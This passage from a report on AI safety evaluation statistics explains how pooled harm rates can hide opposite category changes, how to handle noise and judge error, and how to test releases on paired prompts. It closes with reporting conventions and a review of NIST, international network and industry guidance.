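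The interval includes fairly good reliability as well as none, and six models and four benchmarks are too few to tell which is right. This is too uncertain to support Gringras's suggestion, in a blog post about the study (*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*), that separate reporting is "a mathematical necessity", at least for these benchmarks. A low G also means only that the average of these four tests may not reflect a general trait that other tests would share, not that the average is noisy.

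One of the reversals behind the estimate is partly a scoring artefact. Gemini 3 Pro ranked second on bias and last on sycophancy, but the scoring program could not read about 70% of its sycophancy answers and counted them as sycophantic. In the direct test, 31.2% of its readable answers resisted the user's opinion, compared with 11.0% for Llama 4.

Large opposing effects also offset each other in the sycophancy results. A map-reduce scaffold splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part separately, and then combines the answers.

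| Answers that resist the user's opinion | Direct | Map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All six models | 29.2% | 31.8% | +2.5 |

Here the opposite changes are between models rather than harm categories. In a follow-up analysis, the scaffold helped when the sub-questions left out the user's political views and values, and hurt when they repeated them. The sub-questions repeated them in half of Opus's cases and a quarter of Llama's.

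Llama 4's safety rates also moved in opposite directions across categories. With map-reduce, its pooled rate over all four benchmarks rose by only 0.9 points, from 67.0% to 67.9%. Sycophancy supplied 500 of the 2,617 prompts, so the gain there added 3.6 points to the pooled rate, and the rate on the other three benchmarks combined must have fallen by about 3.3 points. Part of this movement came from the test format, because map-reduce usually removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions. When Gringras put the options back, this recovered 40% to 89% of the average drop in safety under map-reduce.

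### Differences between models and changes within one

Most of these correlations compare different models at one point in time. They show whether a model that is safer than others in one category is usually safer in another, but not how retraining a model to improve the first category affects the second. In the following invented example, a developer retrains three image generators to produce less nudity.

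| Model | Nudity before | Hate before | Nudity after | Hate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 12% | 5% | 17% |
| B | 20% | 22% | 15% | 27% |
| C | 30% | 32% | 25% | 37% |

Across the three models, the correlation between nudity and hate rates is 1 both before and after, yet the two rates moved in opposite directions in every model. This can happen because some developers have done more safety work overall, which affects all categories, while a single update may affect only one.

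*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) reports a correlation that disappears in this way, though it concerns language ability instead of harm categories. Across ten models in ten languages, higher scores on a general knowledge test went with fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.47). The correlation shrank to −0.03 after removing each model's and each language's average, so almost all of the original relationship came from differences between whole models and between whole languages.

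| Study | What it compares | Evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 models on eight benchmarks | Differences between models |
| Stewart and colleagues | 81 models on HarmBench | Differences between models |
| *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* | Various models on MultiJail | Differences between models |
| Khan and Hadfield-Menell | 13 models on five benchmarks | Differences between models |
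| Gringras, reliability estimate | Six models on four benchmarks | Differences between models |
| Gringras, scaffold effects | Each model with and without a scaffold | Changes in one system, without retraining |

Correlations across models are somewhat useful to a buyer choosing among unfamiliar ones, since a model that refuses most fraud requests will probably refuse most malware requests too. But a developer checking an update needs to know how scores in different categories change within one model. The evidence on that comes from comparisons before and after training, such as the contamination experiments and OpenAI's comparisons of successive releases. In several of these, the category scores diverged.

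A direct test would measure the correlation between changes in different categories' safety scores over many training runs. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses a similar design, but it correlates the rate of unsafe replies with the rate of refusals over the course of each training run of one model, Qwen3-8B. Both rates are ways of scoring responses to harmful requests. The same calculation with separate rates for hate and self-harm would show whether scores in those two categories rise and fall together.

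## Can category changes be told apart from noise and judge error?

Harm categories moved in opposite directions in several of the before-and-after comparisons, but a category can appear to change by chance. If retraining has no effect on safety and each of eleven independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 43% (1 − 0.95¹¹). Half of all false alarms are apparent improvements, but the chance of at least one false regression is still 24%. A developer who investigated every change in the table would spend a lot of time on problems that don't exist.

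Larger tests and better statistics can deal with most of this noise. Judge errors are harder to remove, because a judge that recognises nudity better than hate will still do so when the evaluator adds more prompts.

### Sampling error in small categories

The standard error of a measured rate is its typical distance from the true rate. For a true rate p and n independent outputs, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

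A measured harm rate of 5% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 prompts and 2.2 points with 100. The difference between two releases' rates includes the errors of both, so its standard error is √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

Evaluators usually call a change significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power), the change has to be about 2.8 standard errors. The number of prompts needed for each release is then

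n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise in one category's harm rate from 5% to 7% takes about 2,200 prompts in that category per release, while detecting a doubling from 5% to 10% takes about 430.

Published tests can be much smaller. If OpenAI's gore test had 65 conversations, as its scores suggest, the 9.2-point drop from GPT-5.5 (80.0%) to GPT-5.6 Sol (70.8%) has a standard error of 7.5 points. A drop of 1.2 standard errors could easily be chance. OpenAI's August update then reported a significant loss on gore with a different pair of models, which is better evidence of a regression than the size of the first drop.

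The size of the error also depends on what the rate is meant to describe. *New Report*, a summary by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology of its February 2026 publication, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the test questions but not on the wider range. Similarly, a release may have a clearly higher harm rate on 65 particular prompts without good evidence that its rate is higher on gory requests in general.

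Treating repeated images from the same prompt as independent can make the margin of error too small. Friedrich and colleagues ran 256 prompts 16 times each and reported a harm rate of 15.6%, plus or minus 1.1 points, a margin calculated as if all 4,096 images were independent. But 57% of the prompts never produced an unsafe image, so the other 43% must have averaged 36%. Rates that uneven have a standard deviation of at least 18 points across prompts. Dividing by √256 gives a standard error of at least 1.1 points. The margin for similar prompts in general is about two standard errors, or at least 2.2 points, which is twice the published margin.

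### Correcting for many categories

The simplest remedy for false alarms, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With eleven categories, each change is tested at a threshold of 0.45% instead of 5%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. The stricter threshold requires a larger test. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7% takes about 3,800 prompts per release instead of 2,200, and detecting a doubling takes about 740 instead of 430.

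Large regressions can pass this stricter threshold without very large tests. GPT-5.2 Instant's 9.5-point drop on hate would pass with about 225 conversations per model, and its 6.6-point drop on harassment with about 580.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the changes reported as significant, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The evaluator calculates a p-value for each category and ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. Each p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least that large if nothing had really changed. The cut-off is the largest p-value that is no greater than 5% times its rank, divided by the number of tests. Every change with a p-value at or below the cut-off counts as significant.

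The table applies this to Friedrich and colleagues' image generators, comparing the model trained without flagged pictures to the one trained on data with 1.2% contamination.

| Category | Change in harmful images per 10,000 | Standard errors | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | +183 | 6.8 | under 0.0001 | 0.006 |
| Sexual content | +81 | 3.4 | 0.0006 | 0.011 |
| Weapons or substance abuse | +80 | 3.1 | 0.002 | 0.017 |
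| Animal cruelty | +35 | 2.3 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Violence | +49 | 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.028 |
| Hate | −12 | 1.2 | 0.23 | 0.033 |
| Self-harm | −5 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.039 |
| Disasters | −9 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.044 |
| Criminal planning | +4 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.050 |

Three increases, including the large one in nudity, remain significant under both the Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections. The change in animal cruelty would be significant if it were the only category tested, but it fails the Bonferroni correction and falls almost exactly on the Benjamini-Hochberg limit. Correcting for multiple comparisons therefore removes at most one significant result.

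Evaluators also have to decide which tests to correct. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which compares AI systems' answers with and without search, applies the Benjamini-Hochberg method to its primary tests. It labels the rest exploratory, including analyses of individual benchmarks, and reports uncorrected p-values for them. This is reasonable if the researchers choose the primary tests in advance. Otherwise, a developer writing a safety report could dismiss a bad result by relabeling its category as exploratory.

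Small changes can also be evidence together. When OpenAI compared GPT-5.1 Thinking with its predecessor, ten of the twelve scores that changed went down. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The true figure is somewhat higher because categories such as hate and harassment overlap.

### Using the same prompts for both releases

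Testing both releases on the same prompts makes it possible to compare them prompt by prompt. This removes much of the noise, since some prompts are hard for every model. Let b be the number of prompts that produce harm only with the new release, and c the number that do so only with the old one. The change in the rate is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose 1,000 hate prompts produce 100 harmful images with the old release and 120 with the new one. If we treat the results as two separate samples, the 2-point rise has a standard error of 1.4 points and is not significant. But suppose 80 of the prompts produced harm with both releases. Then 40 produced harm only with the new release (b) and 20 only with the old one (c). Comparing the releases prompt by prompt lowers the standard error to 0.8 points, so the same rise is 2.6 standard errors.

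Pairing can also greatly reduce the number of prompts a planned test needs. If a rise from 5% to 7% consists of 3% of prompts getting worse and 1% getting better, about 780 prompts are enough for 80% power, compared with 2,200 in separate samples.

Some categories may still be too small to show a significant change. In the gore test, the strongest possible paired result is that GPT-5.6 Sol failed six conversations that GPT-5.5 passed, and GPT-5.5 failed none that Sol passed. Six changes in the same direction would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Correcting for the eight categories in the table lowers the significance threshold to 0.6%, so even this result wouldn't be significant.

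Image generators benefit less from pairing because their output is partly random. In the 256-prompt test, 40% of the prompts produced unsafe images on some attempts and safe ones on others, so even two runs of the same model would give different results on many prompts. Generating several images per prompt and comparing the averages recovers some of the benefit.

More images per prompt reduce only the variation within prompts, and only more prompts reduce the variation between them. A statistical model can estimate the two parts separately. NIST gives the example of two reasoning tasks, one about tables and one about logical fallacies, on which a group of language models averaged about 83%. Compared with the logical fallacy task, the table task produced more consistent results when the same question was repeated, but scores varied more from one question to another. An evaluator with a fixed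 budget would want more questions for the table task and more repetitions for the logical fallacy task.

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, measured how repetition affects a safety score. They tested language models in Norwegian on eight scenarios, ten times each, and scored them from 0 to 100. For the safety-trained models, the score from a single run typically differed by 8.3 points from the average of all ten. With nine runs, the gap was 0.9 points, and they conclude that ten runs are enough for their intended comparisons.

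That conclusion is too optimistic, because the nine runs come from the same ten as the reference. Leaving out one run in ten shrinks the gap to a ninth by arithmetic alone, which gives exactly the reported 0.9 points. If the runs are independent, the average of ten new runs would typically be almost 3 points from the long-run average. Ten runs could still reveal a 20-point difference between two models, but a 5-point difference would be doubtful.

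### Borrowing strength across categories

A hierarchical model is a compromise between separate estimates for each category and one estimate for all of them. It assumes that the true changes in the categories are spread around a common average with a standard deviation τ. If the measured change in category k is dₖ, its standard error is σₖ and the average change is d̄, the improved estimate is

d̃ₖ = d̄ + [τ² / (τ² + σₖ²)] × (dₖ − d̄)

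The model pulls less precise estimates further towards the average. Suppose the average change is zero, τ is 3 points, and both hate and self-harm appear to have risen by 10 points. If hate has many prompts and a standard error of 1.5 points, while self-harm has few prompts and a standard error of 6 points, the model estimates a rise of 8 points for hate and 2 points for self-harm.

Most apparent jumps in tiny categories are noise, so this adjustment makes the estimates more accurate on average. But if the self-harm rate had really risen by 10 points, the adjusted estimate of the rise would average only about 2, hiding the kind of regression that category results should expose. Evaluators who use this method therefore also need to look at the unadjusted rate and its standard error. The method works best when changes in one category help predict changes in others, and most of the evidence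 on whether they do comes from comparing different models rather than successive versions of one model.

American and British government bodies both promote methods of this kind. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses a related technique, the generalised linear mixed model, to estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model. In an analysis of 22 language models on three capability benchmarks, the technique often gave narrower margins of error than simple averages, but required more assumptions about the data. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* is a hierarchical framework for evaluations with several levels, such as questions grouped into topics.

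Official guidance on reporting is more general. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a draft, opened for comment in January 2026, that has a section on analysing and reporting the results of language model tests. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of the European Union and nine countries including the US and UK, published *Best Practice* (2026). It recommends measuring the components of a concept separately and checking whether there are enough test items. But it doesn't cover refusal tests, adversarial tests or the interpretation of results, so evaluators of harm rates have to adapt its advice.

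### Variation between training runs

The standard errors so far describe one trained model. Training the same model again on the same data could produce a different harm rate. The reruns by Friedrich and colleagues described earlier combined five trained copies of each model with five random seeds for image generation.

| | No contamination | 1.2% contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest rate in 25 tests | 11.4% to 20.1% | 20.6% to 22.9% |
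| Averages of the five trained copies | 14.5% to 19.3% | 21.6% to 22.0% |
| Overall average | 17.7% | 21.8% |

Rates among the uncontaminated copies varied far more than sampling error can explain, since a rate based on 10,000 images has a standard error of only about 0.4 percentage points. Friedrich and colleagues attribute 55% of the variance to the training seed and 23% to the image-generation seed. Their published grid repeats a row and a column, but the rates still range from 13.5% to 20.1% when the repeats are removed.

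Two uncontaminated models could therefore differ by more than the 4.1 points that separate the two conditions on average. A researcher with only one model of each kind could greatly overestimate or underestimate the effect of contamination. An earlier retraining changed pooled rates by at most 0.4 points, but that close match may have been partly luck, since the same two uncontaminated models had differed by 1.8 points at a checkpoint shortly before the end of training.

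The published 95% interval for the uncontaminated average runs from 16.7% to 18.8%, but it treats all 25 tests as independent when they come from five trained models. Using one average per model widens it to about 15.3% to 20.1%. The interval for the contaminated models, recalculated the same way, is 21.6% to 22.0%. The two intervals don't overlap, so the pooled rate still shows an effect of contamination.

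Friedrich and colleagues give no category rates for these repeated runs, so it is uncertain whether the category results would hold. The p-values in the earlier table show that two particular models differ on nudity. The stronger claim, that contamination caused the difference, rests on the same pattern appearing at several contamination levels.

How much training variation matters depends on the question. A company can ignore it when checking whether the model it is about to release generates more hateful images than the old one, because users will get only that copy. To find out whether a new filter caused the change, the company would have to train several copies with the filter and several without it.

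### Unequal judge error

A judge makes two kinds of error, which researchers describe with two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful outputs that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it passes. The rate that an evaluator observes is

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a judge has a specificity of 0.99 for both nudity and hate, but a sensitivity of 0.9 for nudity and 0.4 for hate. Suppose also that a new release draws less nudity and more hate, by the same amount.

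| | True rate, old | True rate, new | Observed rate, old | Observed rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 20% | 15% | 18.8% | 14.4% |
| Hate | 5% | 10% | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| Average | 12.5% | 12.5% | 10.9% | 9.6% |

The true average doesn't change, but the observed average falls by 1.3 points. Unequal judge error makes an even trade-off look like an improvement. This can happen whenever developers reduce the harms that judges recognise well and neglect the others.

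For a single category, the same formula gives an observed change equal to the true change multiplied by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), if the judge's error rates are the same for both releases. In the example, J is 0.89 for nudity and 0.39 for hate. As long as J is positive, the observed rate moves in the right direction but by too little, so category results are more robust to judge error than the average is. However, judge error increases the amount of data needed. Detecting the rise in hate with 80% power takes about 1,550 prompts per release with this judge, compared with about 430 with a perfect one.

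The judge's error rates may change from one generator to the next. Suppose a newer generator draws clearer images, which raises the judge's sensitivity for hate from 0.4 to 0.6. The observed rate then rises from 3.0% to 4.0%, even though the true rate stays at 5%. This may explain some of the rise in harm rates among newer image generators, since Friedrich and colleagues suspect that judges flag realistic images more often.

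Evaluators can correct the observed rate by solving the formula for the true one:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / J

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after two researchers who published it in 1978. In the example, it turns the observed 2.95% for hate back into (0.0295 + 0.99 − 1)/0.39, or 5%.

Evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human-labelled outputs, and those estimates have errors too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and an adaptive way to build the labelled set that narrows this interval. Rare harms need the most labels. To estimate a sensitivity of 0.4 to within 10 percentage points, people have to label about 92 truly hateful images. If 5% of the images are hateful, a random sample would need about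 1,840 images to include that many.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error. It also notes that using one labelled set for several models assumes that the judge errs equally often on each. An alternative method starts from the harm rate in the human-labelled sample and uses the judge's results on the larger test only to adjust that rate, so it relies less on a poor judge.

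### How well judges recognise each harm

The gap between nudity and hate in the example is realistic. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* compared three commercial or open moderation systems with human labels for 1,500 generated images. The table gives each system's sensitivity, along with Fleiss' kappa, which measures how much the human annotators agreed (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

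| Category | Human agreement | OpenAI Moderation | Amazon Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.85 | 68.6% | 63.4% | 37.2% |
| Sexual content | 0.85 | 30.4% | 70.7% | 20.1% |
| Self-harm | 0.80 | 14.9% | 64.9% | 58.5% |
| Stereotypes | 0.62 | 8.2% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Hate | 0.61 | 4.3% | 6.8% | 56.0% |

OpenAI's system found more than two thirds of the violent images but hardly any of the hateful ones. Rekognition flagged no harmless image as hateful, but it found so few hateful ones that J was only about 0.07. With that J, a true doubling of the hate rate from 5% to 10% would appear as a rise from 0.3% to 0.7%, and correcting the observed rate would turn a half-point error into an error of about 7 points.

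Some of these failures are easier to fix than others. OpenAI's system missed 85% of the self-harm images, but it scored a randomly chosen self-harm image higher than a randomly chosen other image 95% of the time, so lowering the flagging threshold for that category would help. It scored hate images higher in the same comparison only 49% of the time, which is no better than chance, so no threshold would help.

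OpenAI's system has no hate category for images, so the researchers counted an image as flagged if it scored highly in any category. The system flagged 4% of the hateful images and, judging by the published precision, roughly a fifth of the other images, probably because many of those were gory. This makes J negative, so if a new release produced hateful images in place of gory ones, its observed hate rate would fall.

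Human labels are also less reliable for some harms. The annotators agreed less about hate and stereotypes, which depend on cultural context and coded symbols. All of the annotators, only eight people, had a Greek cultural background, and people from elsewhere might recognise different symbols. Ambiguity explains only part of the errors automated judges make, since the annotators agreed well on self-harm and OpenAI's system still missed most of it.

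Two judges can also agree that a model has got worse but disagree about how much. In the contamination experiment, raising contamination from 0% to 1.2% increased the pooled rate by 4.1 points according to LlavaGuard, 3.6 according to ShieldGemma, 2.8 according to Stable Diffusion's safety checker and 1.8 according to LlamaGuard. The judges apply different policies, so these gaps are not all errors, but a developer who changed judges between releases could easily mistake such a gap for a trend.

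Gautam and colleagues measured how often small language models missed serious failures when used as judges. The smallest, with four billion parameters, rated 44% of them as minor or acceptable, while two larger ones missed about 10%. The standard was a frontier model's ratings, which were inconsistent in 4% of such cases when it judged repeated runs. These figures are not broken down by harm category. Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend testing judges on current models' outputs and reporting their performance by category, because a judge that worked well on older models may not recognise partial or heavily qualified answers.

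The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* offers a statistical framework for checking automated judges while answering an evaluation's main question. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. A representative sample contains too few examples of rare harms, so evaluators need to add outputs from those categories.

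### The category of the prompt and the category of the image

A judge that recognizes every harmful image as harmful can still put some in the wrong category. The self-harm mismatch described earlier is the largest of several in the results for Friedrich and colleagues' uncontaminated model. The first column below comes from 609 unsafe images in a sample of 4,000 prompts, and the second from the full test of a slightly later checkpoint.

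| Category | Share of unsafe images by prompt | Share of unsafe images by judge's label |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 25% | 16% |
| Violence | 21% | 30% |
| Self-harm | 11% | 1% |
| Sexual content | 10% | 14% |
| Weapons or substance abuse | 10% | 18% |
| Disasters | 9% | 8% |
| Hate | 6% | 3% |
| Criminal planning | 4% | 2% |
| Animal cruelty | 3% | 6% |

The sample had roughly 400 self-harm prompts, and 68 of them (about 17%) produced an unsafe image. In the full test, the judge labelled only 23 of 10,000 images as self-harm. Even if all 23 came from the 1,000 self-harm prompts, the rate would be 2.3%. Both measurements are valid, but the 17% is how often a self-harm prompt produces any unsafe image, while the 2.3% is how often it produces a recognisable picture of self-harm.

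In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, human labels show that self-harm prompts often produced images of violence without self-harm. An image could count under several harms, and 72% of the images from these prompts showed violence, while 34.5% showed self-harm. How two models compare can depend on which harm is counted. The generators AbsoluteReality and FLUX.1-dev both produced violent images for 72% of the self-harm prompts, but only 4% of AbsoluteReality's images showed self-harm, compared with 60% of FLUX.1-dev's.

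A judge that gives each image a single label can also create opposite trends. LlavaGuard labelled 498 images from the uncontaminated model as violence and 23 as self-harm. If a new version of the judge moved 25 borderline images from violence to self-harm, the self-harm rate would more than double, the violence rate would fall by 5%, and the pooled rate would stay the same. This would look like cancellation, although the images had not changed. Rerunning the new judge on the old release's images would expose the error, and allowing multiple labels per image would make such errors less likely.

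## What a safety evaluation should report

A harm rate can change because the model changed, because the prompts or the judge changed, or by chance. A report on a new release has to give readers enough information to tell these explanations apart. Evaluators already have much of that information when they calculate a pooled rate. Most of the extra work is testing small categories properly and checking the judge.

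### Nine conventions

1. Give each category's harm rate, with the number of harmful outputs and the number of outputs tested. Opposite changes then become visible, and readers can calculate an average with their own weights. The counts also make the denominator clear. The cost is a larger test, since every category needs enough prompts to support its own rate.

2. Give an interval for every rate and every change. Of the 210 benchmarks reviewed in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, 94% acknowledge uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer. AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, reports an 89% refusal rate without an interval. Honest intervals are often wide, so a developer may have to admit that it can't tell whether a category changed.

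3. Test both releases on the same prompts with the same judge, and report how many prompts got worse and how many got better. This holds the category mix constant and removes much of the noise. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the best-practice document mentioned earlier, likewise recommends always using the same scoring criteria and graders. It allows different prompts for each model when the aim is to find out the most a model can do. If testers search for new adversarial prompts against each release, they should report that result separately. The developer also has to keep the old release in working order.

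4. Keep safe and adversarial prompts apart, and report how often the model refuses the safe ones. A model that refuses everything has a perfect score on adversarial prompts. Solanke describes a benchmark, NESSiE, that counts a success only if the model both withholds forbidden information and provides authorised information. A joint score like this prevents the trick, but developers still need the separate rates to see which half failed. This convention requires a second set of prompts.

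5. Count blocked and failed outputs in the denominator, and show how many there were. Otherwise, a filter that prevents harm can raise the harm rate. Someone also has to look at the raw outputs. When the National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil rights group, tested language models that recommended houses to buyers, its manual checks found broken prompt templates that automated scoring had missed.

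6. Report the judge's version and its sensitivity and specificity for each category. A judge that misses most hateful images can make an even trade-off look like an improvement. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) adds that the company behind a judge model may withdraw it, which breaks the evaluation. Evaluators who save every output can relabel both releases with a new judge. This is one of the more expensive conventions, because people have to label harmful outputs by hand.

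7. Fix the categories, the margins, the number of prompts and the main comparison before testing. A developer then can't merge two categories to hide a loss. Testers will sometimes discover a harm that the plan didn't anticipate, and they should report it as exploratory instead of leaving it out.

8. Publish the weights of any combined score, along with the range of weights over which the verdict holds. Solanke recommends that every benchmark come with a registry stating exactly what each metric means, what kind of judge it uses and how it combines results. The cost is that published weights invite argument.

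9. Name every regression larger than the margin in the summary. Many readers will see nothing else. Some of the named regressions will be noise, so the summary should say when chance could explain one.

### When the test set changes

When developers replace the prompts, it is safest to run the old release on the new prompts, with the current judge and settings, and compare the two releases only on those prompts. If developers can no longer run the old release, they can publish a standardised rate for both releases and show the effect of the change in category mix separately.

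Releases A and B from the background section show why rerunning is better. With equal weights for nudity and hate, their standardised rate falls by 3.5 points, even though the pooled rate rises.

The standardised rate changes in the right direction, but the estimate is imprecise. Release A's hate rate and release B's nudity rate each come from only 100 prompts. If we treat the results as separate samples, the 95% interval for the change in the standardised rate runs from −9.3 to +2.3 points. The original data therefore can't establish that release B is safer. They show only that the rise in the pooled rate isn't evidence against it.

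A standardised rate also can't correct for hate prompts that are harder or easier on the new list than on the old one. If the old list didn't cover a harm category, there is nothing to standardise, so the developer should give the new release's rate, mark the category as new and leave it out of the combined comparison.

### A sample report for releases A and B

Suppose the developer reruns release A on release B's 1,000 prompts and finds the same rates as before, 10% for nudity and 40% for hate. The developer had set a margin of 3 points for regressions. The remaining details below are also invented. The report could open with this summary:

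> On the same adversarial prompts, release B produced hateful images less often than release A (down from 40% to 35%). Nudity showed no clear change (from 10% to 8%). Neither category got worse by more than our 3-point margin. The average harm rate, with both categories weighted equally, fell from 25.0% to 21.5%.

The results would follow, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Nudity | Hate |
|---|---|---|
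| Prompts, identical for both releases | 100 | 900 |
| Harmful images, release A | 10, or 10.0% (5.5% to 17.4%) | 360, or 40.0% (36.8% to 43.2%) |
| Harmful images, release B | 8, or 8.0% (4.1% to 15.0%) | 315, or 35.0% (32.0% to 38.2%) |
| Prompts harmful only with B | 2 | 45 |
| Prompts harmful only with A | 4 | 90 |
| Change in points | −2.0 (−6.8 to +2.8) | −5.0 (−7.5 to −2.5) |
| Blocked outputs, A and B (counted as safe) | 3 and 3 | 20 and 24 |
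| Failed outputs, A and B (counted as safe) | 0 and 0 | 2 and 1 |
| Judge's sensitivity and specificity | 95% and 99% | 70% and 98% |

A few notes would complete the page:

- Safe prompts: out of 1,000 harmless requests, release A produced 9 harmful images and refused 21 requests. Release B produced 8 and refused 24.
- Combined score: with equal weights, the change is −3.5 points (−6.2 to −0.8). Chance could explain the improvement if nudity had more than about 62% of the weight.
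- Test set: the 13.0% published for release A came from an older list with far fewer hate prompts. On the current list, its pooled rate is 37.0%, compared with 32.3% for release B.

Anyone who saw only the published pooled rates, 13.0% and 32.3%, would probably have blocked release B. The full report supports releasing it, at least on these two harms. The improvement on hate is clear, but the evidence on nudity is much weaker because the data are consistent with a rise of 2.8 points. If the margin had been 2 points, the developer could not have ruled out a regression.

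The developer could settle the question by also running release B on the old list, which has 900 more nudity prompts. If the same proportions of prompts improved and worsened on that list, the interval for nudity would narrow to between −3.5 and −0.5 points.

The judge's error rates also matter here, because it misses 30% of hateful images, which makes the true hate rates higher than the observed ones. If the judge makes errors equally often on both releases, the correction from the previous section gives about 56% for release A and 49% for release B. Release B is still better, but a reader who took its observed rate of 35% literally would underestimate how often it produces hateful images on this test.

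### What official guidance asks for

According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), NIST's draft on benchmark evaluations of language models recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns evaluators against claims beyond the test's intended scope. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes its recommendation to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results".

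Publishing item-level results, meaning the outcome for each prompt, could satisfy several of the nine conventions at once. Anyone who has these results and each prompt's category can calculate the category rates, paired changes and intervals. But the draft recommends only that evaluators consider publishing item-level results, and all of its practices are voluntary.

The Princeton scholars want NIST to go further and recommend reporting the worst outcomes, the severity of failures, and the results of repeated runs. If two models have the same accuracy, one may fail on the same tasks every time while the other fails on different tasks in each run. A developer can fix the first problem by working on those tasks, but average accuracy doesn't show which problem a model has.

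NFHA and 17 other organisations ask for results broken down by race, religion, disability and other legally protected characteristics when AI systems make or inform high-stakes decisions. The same reasoning applies within a harm category, because a model's overall hate rate could fall while it produced more images that demean one group.

A second NIST draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), proposes a template for the documents that developers publish about their models. NIST plans to submit the template to the international standards process. Its default version recommends publishing evaluation results and saying which tests people carried out and which were automatic. Breakdowns and confidence intervals are optional. Under the template, developers should also disclose limitations found in testing that users might not notice, which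 could reasonably include a regression in the hate category.

The template has no evaluation field for how results changed from the previous release. It also defines a model as its architecture and trained parameters, which excludes filters that run alongside it. A developer could complete the template without reporting how many outputs its filters blocked. Amironesei and Dunietz ask reviewers whether the definition should be broader.

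Further guidance from NIST may not fill these gaps soon. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (November 2026) invites comments on a draft about uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something. Uplift studies measure something different from harm rates.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also warns that automatic grading can lead evaluators to focus on whatever a machine can score easily. For image generators, evaluators would then favour measuring nudity over hateful content.

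The Network's document also mentions the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. An appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that results hold outside the test. Internal validity generally means that a result reflects what the evaluator intended to measure and not a flaw in the test, which should rule out comparing releases A and B by their original pooled rates. But the three requirements don't oblige anyone to publish category rates, and a pooled rate can be reproducible even when hate and nudity move in opposite directions.

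### What industry publishes

AILuminate comes closer to the first convention. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, systems receive a grade for each hazard and an overall grade, and MLCommons publishes both. It is also developing a jailbreak benchmark that measures how much a system's safety declines under attack, which keeps ordinary and adversarial results separate.

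Grades are easier to read than rates, but each grade covers a wide range of rates. If the bands for the overall grade also apply within each hazard, a system's violation rate for hate could nearly triple while its grade stayed at Good. Publishing the underlying rates next to the grades would let readers see such changes.

A grade on this scale also depends on whether both systems were tested on the same prompts. If release A were the reference system, MLCommons would grade release B as Fair on its original pooled rate, which is 2.5 times release A's. On identical prompts, release B's rate is 0.87 times release A's, which would earn a Good.

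MLCommons also restricts selective reporting in a way the official guidance doesn't. Its terms of use allow companies to cite results under the AILuminate name only if they refer accurately to official, published results. A company therefore can't run the test privately many times and advertise its best score as an AILuminate result.

Some social media companies, such as Meta, have published prevalence figures for individual policy areas. Prevalence is the estimated share of all content views that showed material breaking a given rule, such as the rule on nudity. It has a clear denominator and, unlike an adversarial test, it measures what people encounter.

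An image service could publish the share of its generated images that fall in each harm category. Because these figures come from live traffic, the service would also need to publish the number of requests in each category and test each release on fixed prompts.

### What disclosure costs

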